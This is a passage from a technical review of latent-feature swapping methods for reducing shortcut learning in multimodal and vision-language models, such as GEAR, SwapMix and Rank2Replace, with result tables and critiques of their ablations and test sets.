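|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 40.6% | 72.5% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 76.8% | 85.7% | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| BFFHQ, 1% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 58.8% | 63.5% |
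| BFFHQ, 5% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 80.8% | 78.6% |

On the digits at 1%, swapping did either much better or clearly worse than ordinary training, depending only on which checkpoint was chosen. This happens because checkpoints that rely on the shortcut score higher on biased validation data. The checkpoint with 72.5% accuracy on bias-conflicting digits got 88.5% of the bias-aligned ones right, so it would score about 88% on a validation set that is 99% bias-aligned. The checkpoint with 25.2% accuracy on bias-conflicting digits got 97.1% of the bias-aligned ones right and would score about 96%, so selecting by validation accuracy would pick it.

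The difference nearly disappears on the digits at 5%, where swapping beat ordinary training under both rules. On the faces at 5%, swapping did worse than ordinary training under both rules.

Seo and colleagues also removed every bias-conflicting image from the training data. Any-label swaps can in principle still create the missing combinations. But colour and shape then predict the label equally well, and there are no bias-conflicting images for the weights to emphasise, so both branches can learn colour. Swapping got 0.8% of bias-conflicting digits right, against 0.6% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 21.7% to 38.0%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

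### Planted and natural biases

Researchers who plant a bias usually put a strong cue in nearly every training image. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that natural biases are often different. They measure a cue's strength by how far the mix of labels among samples with that cue differs from the overall mix (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They also measure prevalence, the share of samples whose cue is stronger than a threshold.

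Suppose that 80 of 1,000 clips have a yellow wall and 76 of those are positive, while the other 920 have grey walls and 424 of those are positive. The labels are balanced overall. Yellow has a strength of about 0.83, but grey has a strength of only 0.003 because it barely predicts the label. Only yellow exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 8%.

Kuang and colleagues found the same prevalence, 0.08, for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs. The prevalence was 0.15 for the link between race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, and 1 in the planted benchmarks. They also prove that a two-valued cue can be strongly biased in both values only if the cue and the label are split in nearly the same proportions. Even then, if the split is very uneven, the more common value is only a weak cue.

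"Swapping Spurious Features in Latent Space to Reduce Shortcut Learning in Multimodal Models" tests swapping on versions of the two artificial datasets in which the bias is rarer, weaker or absent. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets.

| Bias in the training data | Colored MNIST, ordinary training | Colored MNIST, swapping | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Corrupted CIFAR-10, swapping |
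|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 53.4% | 67.4% | 35.4% | 39.5% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 54.5% |
| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 74.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 75.2% | 67.9% | 58.5% |

Swapping helped only when the bias was both strong and common. In the other three cases, it lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 points. This is a serious problem for a method meant for unknown biases, because a developer may not know whether the data have a strong bias.

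Kuang and colleagues attribute the loss to samples with no biased cue, such as the 920 clips with grey walls. The bias branch can classify those clips only by learning the faces. Once it does, the clips' weights fall, and the robust branch learns less from most of the useful data. The swap is not the only cause, since Learning from Failure has no swap and fell even further on unbiased digits, to 70.2%.

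Their remedy is to cut the bias branch's training images into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shapes but keeps colours and textures. This raised swapping to 92.2% on unbiased digits and 70.5% on strongly biased ones. Swapping was still slightly worse than ordinary training when bias was rare, weak or absent. The remedy also requires knowing that shape defines the label, so it is less general than the original method.

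A digit's colour can be changed without affecting its shape, but natural cues may be harder to separate from the label. Lee and colleagues give age and gender as an example of attributes that are hard to disentangle completely. Natural data can also contain several cues at once, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* warns that reducing reliance on one may increase reliance on another.

Seo and colleagues tested two cues together by selecting CelebA photographs in which smiling was correlated with being female and young. Swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 53.8%, but accuracy on images with the same biases as the training data fell from 96.6% to 79.6%.

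## Tests on sentiment in text, audio and video

Sun and colleagues tested GEAR on two collections of YouTube monologues with no artificially added bias. MOSI has 2,199 clips from 93 videos, and MOSEI has 22,856 clips from 3,837 videos. To measure accuracy, they turned each predicted score into a positive or negative label. Except where noted, the results below leave out neutral clips, which have a score of exactly 0.

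### How the researchers built the test sets

Sun and colleagues built out-of-distribution test sets by discarding clips from the ordinary test sets until certain features no longer predicted sentiment, because they could not recolour real videos as others had recoloured digits. They made four sets for each dataset: one balanced for words, one for audio, one for video, and one for all three.

For the words, they used simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes to the selection of clips. It keeps a change if it makes each word's use more equal between positive and negative clips. It also accepts some changes that make the balance worse, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre selection. In a perfectly balanced set, "movie" would appear in as many positive clips as negative ones.

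Audio and video have no ready-made units like words, so the researchers used k-means, which groups clips with similar measurements. They formed 100 clusters each for audio and video and treated each cluster as one attribute, such as a blue background. They then discarded clips at random until each cluster had equal numbers of positive and negative clips. From a cluster with four positive and six negative clips, they would keep all four positive clips and four of the negative ones. Labeling every clip in that cluster negative would be 60% accurate before this step and 50% accurate after it. For the fourth set, they used simulated annealing to balance the words and both kinds of cluster together.

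### What a balanced set can measure

No single word or cluster predicts sentiment in a perfectly balanced set. If two models do equally well on the ordinary test but one does better on the balanced set, that model probably relies less on individual words or clusters.

However, those words and clusters are not necessarily spurious. The search balances "great" as well as "movie", so every positive clip containing "great" has to be matched by a negative clip that also contains it, perhaps one in which a speaker says the film could have been great. Such clips are hard to classify even for a model that uses no shortcuts. A drop in accuracy on the balanced set therefore reflects the loss of real evidence as well as shortcuts.

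The video clusters have the same problem. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used visual features for these datasets that include facial muscle movements, facial landmarks and head pose. GEAR's features were probably similar, in which case the clusters would group similar faces rather than similar backgrounds. Balancing a cluster of smiles removes evidence of sentiment, and a model given only facial measurements can hardly learn a shortcut from the background.

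One of Sun and colleagues' examples is open to doubt. Self-MM, a rival model, labelled a clip of a smiling woman against a white background as negative, while GEAR labelled it as positive. Sun and colleagues attribute Self-MM's label to the background, because 22 of the 35 training videos with white backgrounds were mostly negative. But if white backgrounds had no link with sentiment and both labels were equally common, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time.

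The balanced sets also do not test GEAR in a new setting, because their clips come from the same collections as the training clips. The sets are balanced only for single words, so combinations of words may still be unbalanced.

### GEAR's results

Sun and colleagues compared GEAR with six other models. The table gives the accuracy of GEAR and of the best baseline on each test set. The last row gives averages over the four balanced sets.

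| Test set | MOSEI, GEAR | MOSEI, best baseline | MOSI, GEAR | MOSI, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.88% | 85.47% | 84.96% | 84.81% |
| Balanced words | 82.33% | 81.23% | 82.10% | 81.28% |
| Balanced audio | 83.48% | 81.81% | 84.31% | 84.37% |
| Balanced video | 83.05% | 81.70% | 84.39% | 83.76% |
| All three balanced | 81.22% | 79.60% | 82.09% | 80.54% |
| Average of the balanced sets | 82.52% | 81.07% | 83.22% | 82.28% |

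On average, GEAR led the best baseline by 1.45 points on the balanced MOSEI sets and by 0.94 points on the balanced MOSI sets. Its lead was smaller on the ordinary tests, at 0.41 points on MOSEI and 0.15 points on MOSI. A method that reduces reliance on the training data's correlations should produce this pattern. When neutral clips counted as non-negative, Self-MM scored 84.69% on MOSEI's ordinary test and GEAR scored 84.06%.

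The baselines lost only about 3 to 7 points between the ordinary test and the set with all three modalities balanced. Models trained in the ordinary way on coloured digits lost far more when the colour stopped predicting the digit. This difference fits Kuang and colleagues' argument that natural biases are often weaker or rarer than planted ones. The smaller drop also leaves less accuracy for a debiasing method to recover.

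On MOSI, balancing the words accounted for nearly all of GEAR's drop in accuracy. Compared with the ordinary test, its accuracy was 2.86 points lower with balanced words, 0.65 points lower with balanced audio, 0.57 points lower with balanced video, and 2.87 points lower with all three balanced. This would be expected if words carry most of the information. Jiang and colleagues' own model reached 87.8% on the ordinary test from text alone, and 89.8% with all three modalities.

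On MOSEI, audio and video mattered more. GEAR's accuracy was 3.55 points lower with balanced words, 2.40 lower with balanced audio, 2.83 lower with balanced video and 4.66 lower with all three balanced.

### How much the swap contributes

GEAR combines the swap with sample weights and the GMAE loss, so its lead over the baselines does not measure the effect of swapping alone. Sun and colleagues therefore removed one part at a time and tested each version on the set with all three modalities balanced.

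| Version | MOSEI | MOSI |
|---|---|---|
| Full GEAR | 81.22% | 82.09% |
| No swap | 80.32% | 81.47% |
| No sample weights | 78.84% | 81.37% |
| Absolute error instead of GMAE | 79.88% | 80.12% |
| Best baseline | 79.60% | 80.54% |

Removing the swap lowered accuracy by 0.90 points on MOSEI and 0.62 points on MOSI, but GEAR still beat the best baseline on both datasets. Removing the sample weights lowered accuracy by 2.38 and 0.72 points, and replacing GMAE lowered it by 1.34 and 1.97 points. Of the three changes, removing the swap lowered accuracy the least on both datasets, though on MOSI the difference from removing the sample weights was only 0.10 points.

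A small effect is consistent with the earlier derivation. At GEAR's swap weight of 0.3, even a swap with perfect separation would remove only about 23% of the correlation.

#### Is the difference larger than chance?

The swap's gain on MOSI comes from very few clips. Each percentage is an average over three runs, so it should equal the total number of correct predictions divided by three times the number of clips. The scores of all four versions of GEAR are consistent with a set of 322 clips, or 966 predictions over three runs. Full GEAR would then have got 793 right and the version without the swap 787, an average difference of two clips per run.

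The MOSEI set is probably several times larger, so chance differences between clips matter less there. But results also vary with the random seed used in training, and Sun and colleagues do not report how much their three runs differed. A difference of 0.90 points between two three-run averages would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.4 points. For a difference of 0.62 points, the limit is about 0.27.

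Sun and colleagues report a significance test, but it compares full GEAR with the baselines, not with the version without the swap. They used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the clips that only one of them gets right. They report p < 0.05 against all baselines, but this cannot hold for every test set because MAG-BERT scored slightly higher than GEAR on MOSI with balanced audio. If two models differed by a net two clips in a single run, the exact McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.5.

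The full version does better on both datasets, which is mild evidence that the swap helps, but the ablation does not show why. The swap adds a second set of losses for every batch, so the full version also gets more training signal. A version that swapped spurious components only between examples with the same label would have kept that signal and the added variety while preserving the link between the spurious component and the label. If that version had done as well as GEAR, breaking the link would not explain the gain.

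Sun and colleagues also did not report how GEAR performed without the swap on the ordinary tests, so their results don't show whether the swap alone lowers accuracy there. Kuang and colleagues found that Lee and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on images with weak or rare biases. GEAR as a whole does not seem to have this problem.

### Later methods

Two later methods also split the representation and predict from the robust component, but only one of them still uses a form of swapping.

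#### CaMIB

Jiang and colleagues introduced the Causal Multimodal Information Bottleneck (CaMIB) in September 2025. The method compresses each modality, with a penalty on information that does not help predict the label, and then combines the modalities into one vector. A small network assigns each number in the vector a share, *c*, between 0 and 1. Multiplying each number by its share gives the robust component, and multiplying it by 1 − *c* gives the spurious component. For example, a value of 2.0 with a share of 0.9 contributes 1.8 to the robust component and 0.2 to the spurious one.

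CaMIB trains the robust component to predict the label and to stay close to a summary of all the modalities, which it calculates by self-attention. It trains the spurious component to give an uninformative prediction, such as equal probabilities for every class. CaMIB then adds each clip's robust component to spurious components from other randomly chosen clips, and trains on the label of the clip that supplied the robust component. This is an any-label swap, except that CaMIB adds the two components instead of joining them end to end.

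GEAR trains its spurious components to predict the label so that they pick up shortcuts, whereas CaMIB trains its spurious component to carry no information about the label. If that works as intended, CaMIB's spurious component cannot contain shortcuts, because a shortcut predicts the label in the training data. The swap would then break little correlation, and any shortcut the model had learned would be in the robust component, where a swap cannot remove it.

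Jiang and colleagues found that removing the swap worsened several measures on MOSI's ordinary test, and did so more than removing the requirement for an uninformative prediction. They did not report this ablation on an out-of-distribution test, where it would have been more informative.

#### CmIR

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, split each modality's representation without any swapping. Their method, CmIR, makes several noisy copies of each clip's features, with a different amount of random noise in each copy. These copies stand in for recordings made in different environments. CmIR then adds three penalties to the ordinary prediction loss:

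- The first grows with the differences between the robust components of the original and its noisy copies. With four noise levels, as in the out-of-distribution test, this means ten comparisons per clip.
- The second grows with the correlation between the robust and spurious components.
- The third grows with the error in reconstructing the original features from both components together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

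On MOSI's ordinary test, the full method scored 89.6%, while the same network scored 85.8% when it predicted directly from the original features. The full method's score fell to 86.7% without the first penalty, 86.9% without the second and 88.1% without the third.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a change in spurious correlations. If the word "movie" goes with negative sentiment in the original clips, it also does in every noisy copy. A robust component can therefore be unaffected by the noise and still contain the shortcut. Mai and Han acknowledge that their simulated environments may not capture the complexity of real changes in data. They also prove that an invariant representation lowers the worst-case error, but they assume that the representation is already invariant across all environments.

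Mai and Han's own check of the two components suggests that the spurious one contains noise rather than shortcuts. On MOSEI, a predictor using only the robust component reached 87.8% accuracy, while one using only the spurious component reached 62.8%, the same as labeling every clip positive. The spurious component was better at predicting how much noise a copy contained. They take these results as evidence that the components are well separated. But a component that contained shortcuts should score above 62.8% on an ordinary test set, where the training data's correlations still hold.

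The amount of noise also had little effect. On the out-of-distribution test, accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 84.6% as the basic noise level varied from 10⁻⁷ to 1. Noise of 10⁻⁷ is practically no noise, so the simulated environments may not be the main source of CmIR's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.7% at the weakest setting, which was below 10⁻⁷. Neither of these two settings adds meaningful noise, so the gap of about 3 points between them probably reflects variation between training runs.

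#### Why the scores are not comparable

Both Jiang and colleagues and Mai and Han report 84.4% out-of-distribution accuracy on MOSI for their own method and 82.1% for GEAR, but the scores come from different test sets.

The two later papers used a set from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022). That study made a new split of MOSI's 93 videos, with 59 for training, 10 for validation, 12 for an ordinary test and 12 for an out-of-distribution test. It also used simulated annealing, but to make the links between words and sentiment differ from those in the training data rather than to balance them. The four scores that the later papers list for GEAR, including the 82.1%, match its results on its own word-balanced set.

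The table shows how much the choice of test set matters. CLUE, the method from the 2022 study, subtracts a text-only model's prediction from the full model's. ITHP, a 2024 method, compresses the modalities but does not separate robust from spurious features. BERT and DeBERTa are the language models that process the words.

| Method | Language model | 2022 test set | GEAR's word-balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
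| Self-MM | BERT | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| CLUE | BERT | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| GEAR | BERT | – | 82.1% |
| ITHP | DeBERTa | 81.3% | – |
| CaMIB | DeBERTa | 84.4% | – |
| CmIR | DeBERTa | 84.4% | – |

Self-MM scored about 3 points higher on GEAR's set than on the 2022 set, which is more than the 2.3-point gap between GEAR and the two later methods. The choice of test set can also change the ranking. CLUE beat Self-MM by 1.8 points on the 2022 set but had no advantage on GEAR's set.

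The methods also use different language models. On MOSI's ordinary test, Jiang and colleagues report that replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised one earlier method's accuracy from 85.2% to 87.2% but lowered another's from 86.1% to 84.2%. ITHP is a fairer reference for the two later methods because it also uses DeBERTa, and both beat it by about 3 points on the 2022 set.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of swapping. The closest compares CaMIB, which swaps, with CmIR, which does not, but the two methods also differ in many other ways. Both scored 84.4%, and CmIR did better at sorting clips into seven levels of sentiment (48.5% against 45.0%). This suggests that a method can do well on this test without swapping.

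A direct test of the swap would replace only that step and keep GEAR's encoders, losses and data. *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-branch system for medical records that resembles Lee and colleagues' method but penalises mutual information between the two components instead of swapping. In one version, removing the penalty lowered the AUROC for predicting deaths among hospital patients from 0.911 to 0.895. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the penalty with a swap.

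## Swapping object and context features in vision-language tasks

GEAR and CaMIB have to learn which part of a representation is spurious. Images allow another approach because an object and its surroundings occupy different places. An object detector or similar network can turn one image into several vectors, one for each object or region. If an outside source indicates which regions matter for the task, a method can keep their vectors and replace the rest with vectors from other images. This approach needs no bias branch, so the spurious cue does not have to be easier to learn than the robust feature.

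Context can still leak into object features. For example, the vector for a bird may hold information about the water around it. The spurious cue may also lie in the same region as the evidence. A region that shows a person's hair colour, for instance, often also gives clues to their gender.

### Irrelevant objects in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as "What color is the woman's dress?" *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li et al., 2022) measured how often the answer changes when an object unrelated to the question changes.

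The researchers used GQA, a dataset that lists the reasoning steps for each question and the objects involved in each step. To answer "What color is the statue in front of the trees?", a model has to find the trees, find the statue in front of them and identify its colour. Objects that appear in none of the steps count as context. The models receive one vector for each detected object, so the researchers matched detected objects to annotated ones by how much their bounding boxes overlap.

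SwapMix replaces a context object's vector in two ways:

- A class swap uses an object of a similar class, such as a car for a bus. Similarity between word vectors for the class names determines which classes qualify, which avoids putting a computer on the roadside.
- An attribute swap uses an object of the same class with different attributes, such as a yellow bus for a red one.

The test makes ten swaps of each kind for every context object, changing one object at a time, so an image with ten context objects gets 200 altered versions.

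#### Two measures of robustness

Context reliance is the share of correctly answered questions for which at least one swap changes the answer. Effective accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly on the original image and on every altered version. The two are linked:

effective accuracy = accuracy × (1 − context reliance)

Context reliance is a worst-case measure, so it can be high even when a typical swap has little effect. If each of 200 swaps had an independent 0.3% chance of changing the answer, context reliance would be 45%.

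The changes seem to be concentrated in certain questions. With five swaps of each kind, MCAN, an attention-based model, had a context reliance of 38.1%. Doubling the number of swaps raised this to only 45.1%, whereas it would have risen to about 62% if all questions were equally fragile and the swaps independent.

#### Results for two models

Gupta and colleagues tested MCAN and LXMERT, which was pretrained on large collections of images and text. They also trained a version of each on the annotated class, attributes and position of every object instead of the detector's vectors. The table includes results from training with SwapMix.

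| Model and input | Accuracy | Context reliance | Effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, detector vectors | 70.6% | 45.1% | 38.8% |
| The same, trained with SwapMix | 61.0% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| MCAN, annotated objects | 90.3% | 16.4% | 75.5% |
| The same, trained with SwapMix | 88.1% | 11.7% | 77.8% |
| LXMERT, detector vectors | 83.8% | 10.1% | 75.3% |
| The same, trained with SwapMix | 83.7% | 7.3% | 77.6% |
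| LXMERT, annotated objects | 91.6% | 18.9% | 74.3% |
| The same, trained with SwapMix | 91.5% | 17.3% | 75.6% |

With detector vectors, LXMERT looked far more robust than MCAN, but its pretraining data included images from the GQA validation set used for this test, so the researchers advise caution about the result. With annotated objects, LXMERT was slightly less robust than MCAN.

Using annotated objects reduced MCAN's context reliance from 45.1% to 16.4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that much of the reliance comes from poor visual features, which force a model to guess from the surroundings. The detector's boxes may also contribute because they can overlap, so replacing the vector of an "irrelevant" object may remove part of a relevant one.

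Some of the answers seem to have changed because the model confused two objects, rather than because it had learned a correlation. In one example, the question was about the colour of a person's shorts, and the researchers replaced a blue signboard with a green one. The model's answer changed from grey to green, so it had probably taken the colour from the signboard.

#### SwapMix as training

For training, Gupta and colleagues replaced each context object with probability 0.5, choosing a class swap or an attribute swap with equal probability. The answer to the question stayed the same. The swaps made training take 1.4 times as long.

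Effective accuracy rose in all four settings, by 1.3 to 5.8 points, but MCAN's ordinary accuracy with detector vectors fell by 9.5 points. The researchers attribute this drop to the model having used correlations in the context to get answers right. That is plausible, but the same training lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points with annotated objects, so the larger drop may come partly from swaps that removed real evidence.

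The gains in effective accuracy are also hard to interpret because the test used the same kinds of swap as the training. A model could adapt to replaced objects without becoming more robust to new scenes. The choice of donors also limits which shortcuts the training can remove. A car in place of a bus still indicates a street, so if street scenes correlate with a particular answer, the swap largely preserves that correlation.

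### Ranking regions with a vision-language model

Few datasets list the reasoning steps that SwapMix needs. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) gets similar information by using a vision-language model to identify which regions of an image matter. It then uses the model's output to train a small image classifier on regions from different images. This classifier takes only images as input. The vision-language model guides the swap, but the method does not correct the model's own shortcuts.

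#### Slots and their ranking

A pretrained network called FT-DINOSAUR divides each image into seven regions and produces a vector of 256 numbers, called a slot, for each. A slot may correspond to an object, part of an object or a piece of background. For each slot, the method also makes a picture that shows only its region, with everything else in grey.

The vision-language model Qwen3-VL then ranks these pictures by how much they help with the task, without access to the original image or its label. Regions that show only relevant evidence come first, then regions that mix it with other content, and then regions without any. For Waterbirds, the instructions count features such as the beak, wings and plumage as evidence, but not water, vegetation or sky alone.

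Feng and colleagues say the method needs no environment labels and no prior search for biases. This is true for individual images, but the instructions contain knowledge of the bias. For example, the Waterbirds prompt includes a request for a classification "robust to background changes". A developer who knows what defines the label can write a prompt without knowing the spurious cue, but naming likely cues may help.

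#### The replacement equation

Let *z*(*i*, *r*) be the slot with rank *r* in image *i*, where rank 1 is the most relevant. The method randomly reorders the batch to give each image *i* a donor *d*, then computes

new *z*(*i*, *r*) = (1 − *m*) × *z*(*i*, *r*) + *m* × *z*(*d*, *r*)

For each slot of rank *r*, *m* is 1 with probability *q*ᵣ and 0 otherwise. The image takes the donor's slot of the same rank if *m* is 1 and keeps its own if *m* is 0. By default, *q*ᵣ is 0 for rank 1 and 1 for every other rank, so the image keeps its top slot and takes the other six from the donor. The image also keeps its label.

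Because the random order ignores labels, this is an any-label swap in which the top slot acts as the robust component and the other six as the spurious component. It is a stronger intervention than the swaps in GEAR or Lee and colleagues' method because the classifier trains only on the new vectors, while those methods also train on the originals. If the separation is perfect, the lower slots contain no information about the label, except when an image is its own donor, which happens about once per batch.

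The separation is unlikely to be perfect, because the grey mask applies only to the pictures given to Qwen3-VL, while FT-DINOSAUR computes the slots from the whole image. The vector for the bird could therefore contain traces of the background that the mask hides in the bird's picture.

#### Results

The classifier has one hidden layer of 64 units and takes all seven slots as input. Feng and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. NICO++ has 60 object classes, and its test images come from two kinds of environment absent from the training data. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

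| Training | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slots in their original order | 71.72% | 47.77% |
| Ranked slots | 75.96% | 55.48% |
| Ranked slots with replacement | 80.43% | 65.28% |
| Ranked slots with replacement and IRM | 81.96% | 72.68% |

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) penalises a classifier whose final step could be improved by adjusting it to one environment. It requires an environment label for each training image, which Qwen3-VL supplied. IRM without ranking or replacement reached 57.64% on the worst group, so the two approaches complement each other.

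Ranking alone gave a 7.7-point gain because the classifier has separate weights for each position in its input. In the original order, the bird might appear in any of the seven positions, but ranking usually puts it in the first. Deep Sets, a classifier that treats the slots as an unordered collection, avoids this problem. It reached 55.84% without ranking, almost the same as the original classifier with ranked slots. Replacement then raised Deep Sets to 66.21%.

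Replacement itself therefore adds about 10 points with either classifier. The gain was similar across five different vision-language models used for ranking, at 9.4 to 11.0 points, although final accuracy ranged from 55.99% to 65.28%.

Qwen3-VL reached 63.67% accuracy on the worst group when it classified the test images directly, so the small classifiers did slightly better than the model that guided their training. The original classifier has little practical use, because it needs Qwen3-VL to rank the slots of every new image. Classifying an image this way takes 271 milliseconds, about twice as long as classifying it directly with Qwen3-VL. Deep Sets needs the rankings only during training and then takes about 4 milliseconds per image.

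#### The weak result on CelebA

Results vary widely between datasets around the average, so the next table gives worst-group accuracy for each one. Last-layer retraining refits the final layer on data with balanced groups, using environment labels from Qwen3-VL. Slot deletion keeps only the highest-ranked slots, with the number chosen on validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | NICO++ |
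|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original order | 37.12% | 51.67% | 43.52% | 58.75% |
| Last-layer retraining, original order | 46.26% | 84.05% | 52.55% | 52.07% |
| Slot deletion | 59.50% | 53.33% | 68.98% | 67.82% |
| Rank2Replace | 63.08% | 60.93% | 68.75% | 68.35% |

On CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the cue is gender, Rank2Replace scored 23 points below last-layer retraining. Poor ranking is unlikely to be the main cause, because a human annotator who checked 40 training images found clear evidence of hair colour in the top slot of 37.

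A more likely cause is that the top slot also contains the cue. The length and style of someone's hair can suggest their gender, and the slot may also hold information about the face. Replacing the other six slots does not remove this information. Last-layer retraining changes the classifier instead, so it can reduce the classifier's use of gender wherever the information is stored. Waterbirds and MetaShift suit replacement better because their cues are mostly outside the animal.

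#### What happens when the ranking is wrong

Feng and colleagues also replaced the model's rankings with arbitrary ones, still keeping the top slot and replacing the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 36.14% with random rankings and 43.16% when the largest region came first, both below the 47.77% for ordinary training on unranked slots.

A random ranking usually puts the bird in a lower rank, where a donor's bird replaces it while the label stays the same. This harm is expected when robust information leaks into the spurious component of an any-label swap. The same thing happened when the researchers kept the correct ranking but replaced every slot, including the top one, half the time. Worst-group accuracy fell to 42.81%, compared with 55.48% for ranked slots without replacement.

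Qwen3-VL's rankings were much better than random. In a sample of 180 training images, 161 had at least one slot that the annotator judged to contain clear evidence, and the model put such a slot first in 154 of them. The division into regions was a bigger problem than the ranking. Of the 26 images without clear evidence in the top slot, 19 had no clear evidence in any slot. Those 19 images included 5 of the 10 waterbirds on land, the rarest group in Waterbirds.

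### Donor tests

The default method takes all six replacement slots from one donor. Feng and colleagues compared this with other ways of building the replacements:

| Source of the lower slots | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One donor for all six slots | 80.43% | 65.28% |
| A random choice between two donors for each slot | 80.57% | 65.43% |
| A separately drawn donor for each slot | 80.58% | 66.18% |
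| The average of two donors | 80.47% | 65.10% |

Separate donors did best on the worst group, but only by 0.9 points, which is about the variation between runs. Keeping a donor's slots together therefore seems to matter little here, even though separate donors can produce combinations that never occur in one photograph. The same may be true of GEAR's choice between one donor for a whole clip and one for each modality, although nobody has tested it.

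None of these rules use labels. Feng and colleagues did not try donors with the same label as the recipient, so, as with GEAR's ablation, the results don't show how much of the gain comes from breaking the link between background and label.

### Replacing slots or deleting them

Deleting the lower slots is a simpler remedy if they are only a source of shortcuts, but it reached an average worst-group accuracy of 62.41% over the four datasets, compared with 65.28% for replacement. Deletion did about as well as replacement on MetaShift and NICO++ but worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. It also requires choosing how many slots to keep, which the researchers did separately for each dataset, whereas they used the same settings for replacement throughout.

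A more controlled comparison keeps only the top slot and fills the other six places with either the image's own slots, zeros, slots from a donor, or random noise with the same mean and spread as real slots.

| Lower slots in training | Lower slots in testing | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image's own | The image's own | 75.96% | 55.48% |
| Zeros | The image's own | 60.88% | 38.60% |
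| Zeros | Zeros | 75.93% | 55.02% |
| Random noise | The image's own | 79.52% | 62.15% |
| Random noise | Random noise | 79.38% | 62.37% |
| A donor's | The image's own | 80.43% | 65.28% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that training with donor slots outperforms training with zeroed slots by 26.68 points when the test images keep all their own slots. This comparison is unfair to deletion because a classifier that has seen only zeros in six of its seven inputs isn't trained to keep the weights on those inputs small, so real values at test time disrupt its predictions. With zeros in both training and testing, the gap is 10.26 points.

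Most of that gap has little to do with images. Using random noise in both training and testing gave 62.37%, about 7 points more than using zeros. Zeros and noise are equally uninformative about the label, so the noise cannot have helped by breaking a correlation that the zeros left intact. It probably acted as regularisation by making the training examples harder to memorise. The classifier's first layer has about 115,000 weights, while MetaShift has only 1,360 training images.

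Real donor slots added about 3 more points, more than the variation between runs. They may help because they resemble the slots that the classifier receives in testing, including how their values vary together. Independent random noise lacks this structure.

Replacing the lower slots with zeros gave a worst-group accuracy of 55.02%, almost the same as leaving them unchanged (55.48%), so removing the visible context did not help by itself, at least on average. The top slot may have kept enough of the cue to mislead the classifier, and the deleted slots may have held some useful evidence. Either way, the 10-point gain from replacement does not show exactly how much the swap reduced shortcut learning.

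### Recombining embeddings in CLIP without training

Rank2Replace trains a new classifier and leaves the vision-language model unchanged. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead correct the predictions of CLIP, a vision-language model, at test time without changing its weights.

#### Separating the object from the background

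The versions of CLIP in this study divide an image into small patches and use attention to pass information between them. The final image vector is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, and the attention contributions can be traced to individual patches. Peng and colleagues checked that the attention contributions hold nearly all the information needed to recognise objects. In one model, replacing them with their average over a batch reduced ImageNet accuracy from 68.58% to 0.13%, while replacing all the other contributions in the same way reduced it only to 67.09%.

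The method compares each patch's contribution with the text for every class. A patch that matches a class well counts towards the object, and one that matches no class well counts towards the background. Weighted averages of the patches then give an object vector and a background vector.

This step can repeat CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP associates water with waterbirds, a patch of water may match the waterbird text well enough to count as part of the object.

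#### Correcting the score

CLIP's score for a class, *S*, measures how closely the image vector matches the text vector for that class. The first correction subtracts the score of the background alone:

corrected score = *S*(image) − *S*

This removes any advantage that the water in a picture gives "waterbird" by itself, but keeps any extra evidence from the combination of object and background.

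The method then places the object in other scenes by mixing vectors:

new vector = α × object + (1 − α) × scene

Good values of α were between 0.5 and 0.7. The scenes come from photographs of places, the backgrounds of other test images in the batch, or text descriptions, which work because CLIP puts text and images in the same space. None of these sources requires labels for the test images. For each new vector, the method calculates the class score and subtracts the score of the added scene. It then averages the results over many scenes and combines the average with the corrected score of the original image.

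The algebra suggests that the recombination does less than it seems to. CLIP's score is a dot product, so the score of a mixture is the mixture of the scores, apart from a step that rescales each new vector to length 1. Ignoring that step,

α × *S*(object) + (1 − α) × *S*(scene) − *S*(scene) = α × [*S*(object) − *S*(scene)]

Averaging this over many scenes gives the object's score minus the average scene's score, multiplied by α. The swap therefore mostly adjusts each class's score, lowering it for classes that match the chosen scenes well. Swapping during training is different because the new combinations can change what a network learns.

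#### Results by group

The table gives zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds for one medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16.

| Source of scenes | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 95.57% | 63.81% | 50.93% | 85.98% | 77.20% |
| Photographs of places | 92.90% | 86.39% | 70.87% | 79.13% | 86.40% |
| Other test images | 88.16% | 82.88% | 82.71% | 87.54% | 85.43% |
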